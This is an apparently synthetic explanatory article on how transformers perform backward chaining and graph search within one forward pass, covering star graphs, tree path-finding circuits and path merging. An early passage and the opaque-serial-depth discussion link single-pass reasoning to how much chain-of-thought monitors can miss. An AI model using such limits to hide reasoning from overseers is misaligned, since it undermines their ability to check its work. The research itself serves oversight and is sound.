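# Backward Chaining and Goal-Directed Multi-Step Reasoning in a Single Forward Pass

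## One forward pass, and reasoning backward from a goal

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To choose each token, the model runs its whole network once on the text so far, which is called a forward pass. Most current models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought spreads the work over many forward passes and leaves notes that people can read. Without it, a model has only one pass to choose its next token. Suppose a model must name the first step of a route without writing anything down beforehand, and the right step depends on a goal several steps away. If the model reasons backward from the goal to find that step, it must do so within a single forward pass.

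The network might use backward chaining, starting at the goal, finding what leads to it, then finding what leads to that, and continuing until it reaches the current position. But it could also search forward from the start, retrieve an answer stored in training, or guess. Any of these can produce the same correct token, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which method the network used.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that even a model that writes out its search still has to pick each next step, and in the worst case it must search inside the forward pass to avoid a wrong one. This also matters for safety. Overseers read chains of thought to see what a model is doing, and that works better if hard reasoning has to appear there, so how much a model can do in a single pass affects how much they can miss.

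### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the picture that most later work uses: each token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ is

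$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores how relevant the other positions are and copies over a mix of their information, weighted toward the most relevant. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

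Because layers add to the stream, an early layer can leave an intermediate result there for a later layer to use. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found that some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. Multi-step reasoning in one pass depends on this communication. For example, layer 3 might write the name of a node, and layer 4 might then look that node up. Because the layers run in a fixed order, the number of layers limits how many dependent operations can follow one another.

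Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. If a prompt lists the connection 1–5 as two tokens, "1" and then "5", a masked model has to combine them at the 5 or later, because the position of the 1 can't attend to the 5. Saparov and colleagues left the mask out of their small models because the edges came in random order and it helps if every token can attend to every other. This difference matters when comparing those models with ordinary ones.

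### What one pass covers

When a model produces its fifty-first token, attention in the new forward pass reads the activations, the internal numbers the model computed and kept at earlier positions. This makes anything the network worked out while reading the prompt available, including partial results computed before it had to produce an answer.

Stored activations give the new pass more information to use without lengthening its chain of operations. Attention in layer 10 can read what layers 1 to 9 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 10 or any higher layer computed there. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and takes it in again as input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base their measure on this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest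 chain of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, and in an ordinary transformer that chain can't extend beyond the forward pass for a single token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a whole run of written reasoning therefore has the same opaque depth as one pass, however long it is.

Some authors use "single pass" to mean everything a model generates in response to one request, including the written reasoning trace, as Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) do in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*. Such an output can take thousands of forward passes, so limits on it don't directly establish limits on one pass. This section uses the narrower sense of one forward pass. For instance, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's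 GPT-5.4 to "none" so that the model had to answer without first reasoning in text.

Looped transformers also complicate the definition. They send activations through the same block of layers several times before emitting a token, so counting distinct layers understates the length of the pass. Sheffield and colleagues instead multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. This may already matter for a deployed model, because Fortune (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design of this kind. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

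### Chaining in either direction

The terms forward and backward chaining come from classical AI, where programs called inference engines applied if-then rules to a store of facts. Forward chaining starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose condition they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the store, and repeats until the store contains the goal. Backward chaining starts with the goal and looks for a rule that would conclude it. That rule's condition becomes the new goal, and the process repeats until it reaches a known fact.

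Saparov and colleagues give an example that shows both forward and backward reasoning. Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals have fur, mammals are warm-blooded, birds are warm-blooded, anything with fur sheds, and anything warm-blooded can shiver. Working forward from "mammal" yields both fur and warm blood, but fur leads only to shedding. Working backward, shivering requires warm blood, which requires being a mammal or a bird. Alice is a mammal, so the proof is complete, and its first step is "Alice is warm-blooded". Each direction has one useless branch, fur going forward and birds going backward. Neither direction takes less work in general, because the work depends on whether more paths fan out from the start or converge on the goal.

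Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which the difference is as large as possible. Their star graph (they call it a path-star graph) has a centre node with several branches of equal length, and the model must get from the centre to the end of one particular branch. Here is a small one with centre 0:

- 0 – 4 – 7 – 2
- 0 – 9 – 1 – 5
- 0 – 3 – 8 – 6

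The model receives the branches as a shuffled list of edges, such as 7–2, 0–9, 8–6, 1–5, 0–4, 3–8, 9–1, 0–3, 4–7, followed by the start, 0, and the goal, 5. It must output the first node after 0 on the path to 5, which is 9.

The edges near the centre don't show which node to choose first. Nodes 4, 9 and 3 each have one edge to the centre and one edge onward, so picking among them at random succeeds one time in three. Memorising training graphs doesn't help either if the experimenter is careful. Xu and colleagues shuffled the node numbers in every graph and removed any training graph that matched a test graph. All the difficulty is in choosing the first node, because the model has to reconstruct the branch from its far end. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) stresses that once the model has that node, it can find each later one with a single edge lookup.

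Tracing backward, the network finds the edge that contains 5 and gets 1. It then finds the other edge that contains 1 and gets 9. A third lookup leads from 9 to 0, the start, so the answer is 9. These steps are serial because the network can't look up the neighbour of 1 until it has found 1. It never has to choose between branches, since only one path leads back from the goal.

A breadth-first forward search advances along all the branches together. It reaches 4, 9 and 3, then 7, 1 and 8, then 2, 5 and 6, which include the goal, 5. It must also keep track of which first node each of these came from, so that it can tell which one leads to the goal. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. If it starts with node 4, it takes three steps to reach 2, goes back to the centre, and needs three more to get from 0 to 5.

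Xu and colleagues worked out the costs for *k* branches of *m* edges each:

| Strategy | Serial steps | What the network must track | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward tracing | *m* | One path | 3 steps |
| Breadth-first forward search | *m* | All *k* branches at once | 3 steps, 3 nodes at each |
| Depth-first forward search | Up to about *k* × *m* | One path, plus the branches already ruled out | 6 steps in the order above, at most 9 |

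With only two branches, a model can take a shortcut by following one and, if it fails, picking the other by elimination.

Xu and colleagues consider backward tracing the most efficient of the three. It clearly is for someone working with pencil and paper, but the case is less clear for a transformer. Attention operates at many positions in parallel, so a transformer can explore many branches at once comparatively easily, and is limited mainly by its number of serial steps. Backward tracing and breadth-first search need the same number of these steps. A model that solves a graph with branches of five edges may be using either method, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. The table also assumes that a network covers one edge per step. A network could finish sooner through path merging, which means computing several stretches of path at the same time and then joining them.

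### Edges, hops, lookahead and layers

Researchers have since tested models ranging from tiny transformers to commercial ones on star graphs, but they don't always count steps the same way. The branches in the worked example have length 3 for Bachmann and Nagarajan, who count edges, and for Xu and colleagues, who count the nodes after the centre. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, includes the centre and would get 4. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) would also give 4, because it numbers the centre 0 and puts the goal of a branch of length *l* at position *l* − 1.

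In the example, tracing backward from the goal finds the answer, node 9, after two lookups, and the third only confirms that node 9 touches the centre. Xu and colleagues count three steps. But they exclude graphs with *m* = 2 because these need no lookahead, since the model can use simple pattern-matching to return the node next to the goal. By the same reasoning, success at depth *m* shows that the model made at least *m* − 1 lookups, but it may not have made more.

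Lookahead is the number of steps a model must search from the start to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. Saparov and colleagues define it as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong path from the start, whichever is shorter. Both lengths are 3 in the star graph. If nodes 4 and 3 were dead ends, the lookahead would drop to 1, because the model could rule them out after searching one step, even though the goal would be just as far away. Distance to the goal is therefore a poor guide to difficulty in irregular graphs.

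A hop is one lookup in a chain of facts. Finding where the singer of a song was born takes two hops, from the song to the singer and from the singer to the birthplace. The model usually has to recall both facts from training, whereas the edges of a star graph are all in the prompt.

"Layer" is the least precise of these units. Brinkmann and colleagues count one block of attention plus MLP as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count attention and MLP as separate layers in their formulas, which would turn a six-layer network into a twelve-layer one. They also ask whether a normalisation operation counts as a separate layer, and because such questions have no principled answer, they prefer to measure depth in elementary operations. Measuring depth still leaves open how many reasoning steps it allows, and one edge per layer is only the simplest guess.

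### Telling backward reasoning from its rivals

A practical test for goal-directed reasoning is to change only the goal. If the goal in the worked example changes from 5 to 6 and the edge list stays the same, the correct first node becomes 3. A network that traces backward should also produce different intermediate results, with 8 where it previously had 1. A breadth-first search would also find the new answer, but it would pass through the same sets of nodes as before and differ only when it matched the goal at the end. A network that had only learned to name some neighbour of the centre should give the same answer as before.

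In this test, both the intermediate computation and the next step should change in the way the new goal requires. Replacing 5 with 1 is a good control. The correct first node is still 9, but the chain leading to it is one edge shorter, so if a network reasons backward, its internal computation should differ even though its answer stays the same. The song question can't be tested this way because it gives a starting point and a series of relations to follow, but no separate goal to swap.

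Half of the test concerns things that never appear in the output, so researchers have to examine the model's internals. For production models, they often draw attribution graphs, which map how internal features influenced one another on a particular prompt. For small transformers, they mostly use three older methods, and Brinkmann and colleagues used all three.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict information from a model's activations. In the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, a probe on the second token of an edge recovered the whole edge after the first layer, with a perfect F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 1.00. On the first token, where the causal mask hides the second, the score was 0.19. A high score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The activations could easily contain a node's name that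 no later layer uses.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that have different correct answers, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output shifts toward the first answer. If the first input has goal 5 and the second has goal 6, copying the right activation should change the second run's answer from 3 to 9. That change would show that the activation affects the choice, but not what it represents, since the same shift would occur if it held the intermediate node 1, the goal 5 or the finished answer 9.

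Causal scrubbing tests a claim about meaning. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain activation represents "the node one edge before the goal is 1". The experimenter replaces it with the activation from a different graph, one with other edges and another goal, in which node 1 also happens to come just before the goal. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer 9. Brinkmann and colleagues score the result by how much of the model's performance survives the swap:

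$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *L* is a loss, a measure of prediction error, for the scrubbed model, for a model that rates all tokens equally, and for the intact model. A score of 1 means the swap did no harm, and 0 means the scrubbed model does no better than chance. A high score is stronger evidence about what an activation represents than patching can give. But it covers only the inputs and components the experimenter chose to test, and the method can only test hypotheses that someone has already proposed.

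## A transformer that climbs a tree from the goal, one level per layer

The clearest known example of backward chaining within a forward pass comes from a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees. A tree branches downward from one node, the root. Every other node has exactly one parent, and in a binary tree no node has more than two children. Nodes without children are leaves. The prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then the goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model has to output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal.

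As in the star graph, only one path leads back from the goal, while the edges near the start don't show which branch leads to it. But these trees can fork anywhere, not just at the centre, and their branches have unequal lengths. The model must write the path beginning at the start, so if it works backward from the goal, it has to do nearly all of the climbing before it writes anything.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer on 150,000 binary trees of 16 nodes each. The model had six layers with one attention head each, a causal mask and about 1.2 million parameters. They report that it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees it hadn't seen. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than 10<sup>17</sup> ways to arrange and number 16 nodes in a binary tree. The model is unusually easy to study because each layer has only one attention pattern to explain.

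### Preparing the edges and the goal

An edge such as 9→5 takes up two tokens in the prompt, the source 9 and the target 5. The head in layer 1 copies the source into the residual stream at the target's position, so that one position holds the whole edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call this edge token concatenation. The head finds the source by position alone, because its weights make each target position attend to the one just before it. From the goal onward, the head attends to the goal instead, so it also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.

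Probes confirm both kinds of copying. The probe for whole edges had an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and recovered them perfectly after it, so the model must join the two ends of an edge in that layer. The F1 score for recovering the goal at the positions where the model predicts the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

### One lookup per layer

In the layers that follow, the head at the last position finds the edge whose target is the node reached so far, and copies that edge's source. Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that do this deduction heads, and write the operation as

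$$[A]\,[B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

A deduction head is the mirror image of an induction head, a common circuit in language models that continues the pattern [A] [B] … [A] with [B]. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, then copies a third vector, the value, from the best match. In a deduction head, the query holds the current node, the key holds the target of an edge, and the value holds the edge's source, which layer 1 put at the target's position.

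Take a small tree with root 3 and goal 5:

- The path to the goal is 3→8→6→14→9→5.
- The side branches are 3→11, 11→7, 11→1 and 6→2.

The model receives these nine edges in some order, then the goal, then the root. It must choose between 8 and 11. At the last position, the layers do the following:

| Layer | Edge that the head matches | Node it writes at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (it copies the goal) | 5 |
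| 2 | 9→5 | 9 |
| 3 | 14→9 | 14 |
| 4 | 6→14 | 6 |
| 5 | 8→6 | 8 |
| 6 | 3→8 | 3 |

If *g* is the goal and *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(*g*) is the node *k* edges above it, layer ℓ writes *p*<sup>ℓ−1</sup>(*g*). A network with *L* layers can therefore climb at most *L* − 1 edges this way, which is five in this model. Layer 1 can't look up a parent because it is still copying the goal to the last position and each edge's source to its target's position. Each lookup after that depends on the previous layer's output, so each needs its own layer.

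The chain has reached the answer, 8, by the end of layer 5, and layer 6 only connects it to the root. If the tree had one more node, 10, above node 3, and the path started there, the correct first move would be 3. The chain would reach 3 in layer 6, but no layer would be left to find that 3 is a child of 10, so the model would not have established that 3 was the next step.

On shorter paths, the spare layers don't climb past the root. If the root is four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. How the network stops isn't settled. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a hackathon report that preceded the full study, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) suggested that the MLPs check whether the climb has reached the root, but they didn't test this.

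After the model writes 8, that token is in the last position. The next forward pass copies the goal there and climbs from 5 again, now over four edges. So the model runs a new backward search for each move, and each search is one edge shorter than the one before.

In another version of the test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model of the same design the same tree with two different goals. They patched activations from one run into the other and measured the effect on the model's choice at the first node where the two paths diverge. Patching the goal's position had a large effect before layer 1 but little afterward, because the head had already copied the goal elsewhere. Patching the position of the branching node, where the model was about to choose the next node, had a very large effect. The choice therefore depends on the goal and is computed at that position. However, a forward search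 could have produced the same effects if it compared its results with the goal there.

Causal scrubbing separates those two cases. In the example, layer 3 should write 14, so its head's output should be interchangeable with the output for any other tree in which 14 is two edges above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance after such swaps at every layer. If the head had been carrying a set of nodes reachable from the root, as in a breadth-first search, or the finished answer, the swaps would have brought in the wrong nodes or the wrong answer from the other tree.

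A head that did nothing would also pass this test, since swapping its output would make no difference. That is unlikely here because the heads attend to the right edges in the right order, and patching at the position where the model chooses has a strong effect. For the first two layers, Brinkmann and colleagues could also read the matching operation directly from the weights. From layer 3 on, interactions between the MLPs and attention heads make this calculation intractable, so the claim that the later heads work like the one in layer 2 is based on scrubbing and the attention patterns.

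### Paths longer than five edges

In a tree of 16 nodes, the goal can be up to 15 edges below the root. When the path exceeds five edges, scrubbing shows that the heads in the first four layers still behave as deduction heads, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads must be doing something besides taking one more step each.

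The extra steps come from other positions in the prompt. Some tokens, such as the commas between edges, carry no information the task needs. Others become redundant, like the source of each edge once layer 1 has copied it. The model uses these positions, called registers, as working memory. While the last position climbs from the goal, each register climbs from some other node, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a subgoal. The last position can then add several edges to its path at once by copying part of a path from a register.

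The example tree can be extended to show how. Put 10 above 3, then 0 above 10, and a new root, 12, above 0. Give 12 a second child, 4, with two leaves, 13 and 15. The tree now has 16 nodes, the goal 5 is eight edges below the root, and the model has to choose between 0 and 4. After four layers, the relevant positions might hold these stretches of path:

- The last position holds 5, 9, 14, 6.
- A register that started from 6 holds 6, 8, 3, 10.
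- A register that started from 10 holds 10, 0, 12.

In layer 5, the last position's chain ends at 6, so it can copy the stretch that begins at 6 and extend its chain to 10. In layer 6, it can copy the stretch that begins at 10, which extends the chain to the root and identifies 0 as the right move. The six layers cover eight edges, whereas plain backward chaining would have stopped at node 3.

The registers' starting nodes don't depend on the goal. Registers inside the edge list have no access to it, because the goal comes later in the prompt and the causal mask hides it. Instead, registers mostly have default starting nodes. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6 regardless of the tree, because the position's vector happens to match node 6's token in layer 1. It starts from another node when 6 hasn't yet appeared in the list, or when 6 is a leaf and so never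 appears as a source.

So although the registers chain backward, their work isn't goal-directed. If the goal changed but the tree didn't, the chains would be the same. The goal matters only when the last position selects which of the prepared stretches to copy. Solving a long path therefore involves something closer to preprocessing, with a goal-directed step at the end, and whether the model can solve it depends partly on whether some register happened to start in a useful place.

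Two experiments support this account. In the first, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to predict which stretch of path each register should hold, then trained a probe to recover it after layer 4. The probe's F1 score was 92.82 out of 100. This is strong evidence that the registers store these paths, though the model might still not use them.

The other experiment replaced the contents of the registers after layer 4 with those from another tree. It measured how this changed the model's preference for the correct child at nodes with more than one child, where the model has to choose. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a marked effect beyond that. The model therefore depends on the registers only for longer paths, and this dependence begins where the *L* − 1 limit predicts.

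However, patching whole positions doesn't show how the stretches of path are joined. If the merging explanation is right, the last position selects a register because the two paths overlap. A direct test would replace that register with one that holds the same stretch of path but comes from another tree, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Brinkmann and colleagues report no such test, and they found that predictions on long paths didn't depend on the registers alone. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a network in which paths merge at every node, so merging isn't unique to this model, but the exact circuit for it here remains unknown.

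### Avoiding leaves

The last two layers also contain a heuristic that helps when chaining and merging haven't found the path. It raises the probability of any child of the current node that has children of its own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a one-step lookahead. At node 6 in the example, the choice is between 14, which leads to 9, and 2, which is a leaf. The heuristic favours 14, because moving to 2 is a mistake unless 2 is the goal. It doesn't help at the root of the extended tree, where 0 and 4 both have children.

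Information about the current node's children appears late. A probe for them had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. A probe for which children were leaves reached 95.76 by the final layer. To find out how the heads use this information, Brinkmann and colleagues traced how each edge changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target and raises the score of its source. Every node already on the path also has its score lowered.

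The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes in the middle of the tree, because each is the target of one edge and the source of another. Leaves that are not children of the current node are only targets, so their scores fall. The scores of the current node's children are not reduced, because the heads skip the edges that lead to them, and children that have their own children also get an increase. This picks out plausible moves with little computation and no search.

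It also takes no account of the goal, which affects how to interpret the model's accuracy on long paths. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving only three for side branches, so most nodes on the path offer no choice and many of the wrong turns are leaves. A path of 15 edges has no side branches at all. A model could therefore do well on the longest paths with little or no long-range reasoning, and paths of intermediate length are a harder test. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, found some evidence of this when they retrained the model. Early in training it did worst on paths of intermediate length, probably, they think, because those trees require more choices between two children.

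### Retraining the model

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the original code and wanted to change three things. The code measured accuracy per token, although the original paper describes accuracy as the share of complete paths that were correct. If 99.7% is a per-token figure, the share of correct paths would be lower, at about 98% for a six-node answer with independent errors.

They also corrected the original paper's description of the trees as a uniform random sample. The generator laid down the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so any node off that path had a lower number than its children. An edge from a higher number to a lower one, such as 14→9, therefore showed that its source was on the path to the goal, and a network could use this clue without following any edges. (The example tree in this section could not have come from that generator,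 because its edge 11→7 lies off the path.)

Maltoni and Ferrara also dropped the separate tokens for sources and targets. Brinkmann and colleagues had given each node one token as a source and another as a target, which makes the lookup easier because a search for the target 9 can't match the source 9. They listed this among their limitations. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the model didn't need separate tokens because it could distinguish the two roles by position.

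With all three changes, a model of the same size got 99.9% of complete paths right on both training and held-out trees. This is strong evidence that such a model can do the task without the clue. Maltoni and Ferrara say their experiments also confirmed the original account of the mechanism. But they only observed the model, without replacing any activations, so the causal evidence still comes from the network trained on the biased trees. They agree that the merging of paths remains unexplained.

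The clue mattered much more in a variant of the task where the model gave a yes-or-no answer. Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and asked whether the goal could still be reached from the root. With the biased trees, the network reached 80–90% accuracy. Without the bias, accuracy stayed at around 50–60%, close to guessing. The same backward climb would have answered many of these questions, but the network didn't learn it from yes-or-no answers alone. Training on whole paths seems to help because it includes easy cases. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal, and the model learned to predict those first.

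Another experiment separates finding the path from writing it in the required order. A network with two layers and no MLPs reached only 54% when it had to write the path from root to leaf. When it could write from leaf to root, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the training data. In that order each new token is the parent of the one before, so one lookup per forward pass is enough, and the written path takes the place of the larger model's stack of deduction heads.

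Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that even one layer is enough if the model first writes the path from goal to root and then writes it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and a second tracks which stage the model is in and switches direction at the root. They also proved that, under the proof's assumptions, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, finds this solution and that it works on unseen trees. The network needs fewer layers partly because each edge is supplied as a single vector that already contains both parent and child, so no layer has to combine them.

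### How far the circuit generalises

The most serious gap in the original analysis concerns edge order. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled edge lists but examined its workings only on lists ordered from the edges nearest the leaves to those nearest the root, where the edge leading to a node always comes after the edges leaving it.

Sheshadri and colleagues had found an additional process when the edges came in other orders. For instance, the position holding the edge 14→10 attended to the earlier edge 7→14 and seemed to pick up node 7. In later layers, some edge positions attended two or three edges back. The causal mask prevents this when the list starts from the leaves, because 7→14 then comes after 14→10. Their model could still find the path in that case, so it didn't depend on the extra process. But on a shuffled list, the last position might find an edge that already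 carried several of its ancestors, and climb more than one level in one layer. The count of one edge per layer is therefore well supported for lists that start from the leaves, but less certain for shuffled lists, which made up most of the training data. Brinkmann and colleagues say that early checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different registers.

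Some evidence suggests that the circuit isn't specific to trees. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model with four heads per layer on strongly connected graphs, in which every node can be reached from every other and several routes may lead to the goal. They found heads in its first three layers that copied the goal, then attended to edges one step before it, then to edges two steps before it. Other heads attended to edges in both directions, which the tree model's heads didn't do. The evidence for this network consists of attention patterns, without the scrubbing that supports the account of the tree model.

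Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether a language model trained on ordinary text would develop anything similar. Their network had a single task and could use almost all of its depth for it. Because each layer has its own weights, the network had to learn the same lookup five times to climb five edges, once in each layer after the first. A language model has many more layers, but it needs them for everything else it does, and repeating one operation across layers would help it only if long chains of that kind were common enough in its training data.

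## Other computations that reach the same answer

The tree network in the previous section passes the goal-change test on short paths because its chain of intermediate nodes changes with the goal. Other trained networks choose correct next steps about as reliably without building such a chain. One kind stores which nodes can be reached from each node and uses the goal only to look up entries. Another compares distances on an internal map of the graph. A chess network represents moves several turns ahead, and its input contains no separate goal.

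### Recording what each node can reach

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies networks with six layers, one attention head per layer and no causal mask. Their task is to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph without cycles. They solve it by path merging, in which each node's position holds a record of the nodes reachable from it within a certain number of steps. In each layer, attention finds a node at the far end of that record and adds that node's own record to it.

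Take a chain of eight edges, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, with start A and goal I. If every merge is as large as possible, the records grow like this:

| After layer | Record at A | Record at C | Record at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | F |
| 2 | B to C | D to E | F to G |
| 3 | B to E | D to G | F to I |
| 4 | B to I | D to I | F to I |

Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge. In layer 2, A's record ends at B, so A's position copies B's record and gains C. In layer 3 it copies C's record, which by then runs to E. In layer 4 it copies E's record, which runs to I. Three merging layers cover eight edges, and *n* merging layers cover 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The tree network's plain climb covers one edge per layer after the first, so it would need nine layers for the same path.

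*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3<sup>*L*</sup> edges across. The distance covered can therefore triple with each added layer, rather than only double.

The records could also run the other way, with each node's position listing the nodes that lead to it. Saparov and colleagues checked the direction in two trained networks, using 100 graphs for each. In one network, nodes on the path copied from the node one step nearer the start in layers 1 and 2, from two steps nearer in layer 3, and from four steps nearer in layer 4. This is the table's doubling pattern in reverse. In the other network, layers 1 and 4 mostly worked backward and layers 2 and 3 mostly forward. The researchers suggest the direction may depend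 on the random numbers a network starts training with.

"Backward" here describes only which nodes a record lists. A network could list every node's ancestors without starting from the goal, much as the tree network's registers do.

### Training graphs without easy clues

Whether a network learns path merging depends heavily on its training graphs. Saparov and colleagues grade graphs by lookahead, the measure of search depth from the first section:

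$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

*P* is the path from start to goal, and the *S*<sub>*i*</sub> are the paths from the start that share no other node with *P*. The proof that Alice can shiver has a lookahead of 2, because the path to the goal and the useless path through fur both have two steps.

They compared three ways of generating graphs of up to 41 nodes:

- **Naive.** The generator places the nodes in a line and draws random edges from left to right. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. Values above 6 are possible but almost never occur.
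- **Star.** These are the star graphs described earlier, with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- **Balanced.** The generator first lays down a path of *L* edges to the goal and adds other branches at least as long. On its own, this would leave clues, since the start would be the only node with no incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. So the generator can also add a chain leading into the start, and it adds further nodes with random parents and children. Every value of *L* is equally common.

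The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some graphs that deep. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was close to perfect on all three types of graph. All three networks had the same design, so the failures came from the training data, not from a lack of layers.

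Generalising to deeper searches was harder. A network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones.

### Tracing the merges

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a computation graph for each input to find out how the successful networks got their answers. The graph shows which attention operations contributed to the answer. Starting in the last layer, they changed one attention weight at a time, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row, and marked the operation as important if the score of the network's answer fell by more than a set threshold. They raised weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a position attends strongly to every token except one, and the exception carries the information.

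They then looked in the earlier layers for weights that affected either the answer or the important operations in the last layer. To learn what each operation depended on, they replaced a node's name in the input with an unused name, or blanked out a token's position, and checked whether the query and key still matched. Finally, they linked operations to the earlier ones that could account for their inputs.

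They did this for 2,000 graphs that the networks hadn't seen in training. They counted a graph as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges led from the node's own token in the first layer to the final position in the last layer. Path merging explained almost all the graphs for the trained networks. The method didn't detect the algorithm in an untrained network, so it is unlikely to detect merges regardless of what a network computes.

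This is good evidence that the networks merge paths, but it has gaps. The analysis discards important operations that fit neither of its two categories, merging and copying from nodes connected to the start or goal. A network could therefore use another method alongside path merging and still count as explained, and Saparov and colleagues say this may happen on some examples. The method also traces only operations that affect the answer, so it would mostly miss a node on an irrelevant branch merging its records. The claim that the networks merge paths for every node at once is therefore partly an inference.

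The merges were often smaller than they could have been. At a given layer, a position might add a record of two nodes when a record of four was available. The networks had more layers than they needed for their training graphs, so they could solve those graphs without doubling the range at every layer. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained up to 12 couldn't go far beyond 12.

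Among networks with eight layers and a fixed width, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size rose. Larger networks didn't clearly help, since on graphs of up to 31 nodes Saparov and colleagues found no relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to find the full solution. The result was similar for networks with a causal mask and the position encoding that most current language models use, and for graphs written as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

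When networks could write out the steps of a depth-first search, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew.

They conclude that standard training probably won't teach transformers to search robustly, whatever their size. But their evidence comes only from small networks trained from scratch on this one task, and they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Eight layers of path merging could in principle cover far longer paths than these graphs contain, so the difficulty was in learning the algorithm, not in having enough layers to run it.

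### What happens when the goal changes

Suppose A has a second branch of eight edges that begins with P and ends with W. If the goal changes from I to W and the edges stay the same, the correct next node changes from B to P. If the network stores a record for every node, the records don't need to change. B's record still runs from C to I, and P's record still ends with W. Only the last operation changes, in which the network looks for a child of A whose record contains the goal.

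*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which this division is explicit. Its network carries out a depth-first search, and at each step it computes a score for every node *v*:

$$z_v = F_v + B A_v - 2B m_v - B$$

*A*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 if *v* is a child of the current node and 0 otherwise. *m*<sub>*v*</sub> is 0 if the search hasn't visited *v* yet and at least 1 otherwise. For a child of the current node, *F*<sub>*v*</sub> is positive exactly when the goal can be reached from *v* within a fixed number of edges. *B* is at least as large as any *F*. For an unvisited child, the terms in *B* cancel, so the score is *F*<sub>*v*</sub>. For any other node, the score is zero or negative. The score is therefore positive only for unvisited children from which the goal is within range.

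The goal affects only *F*. Each edge already has a record with an entry for every node, and the network reads the entry for the goal.

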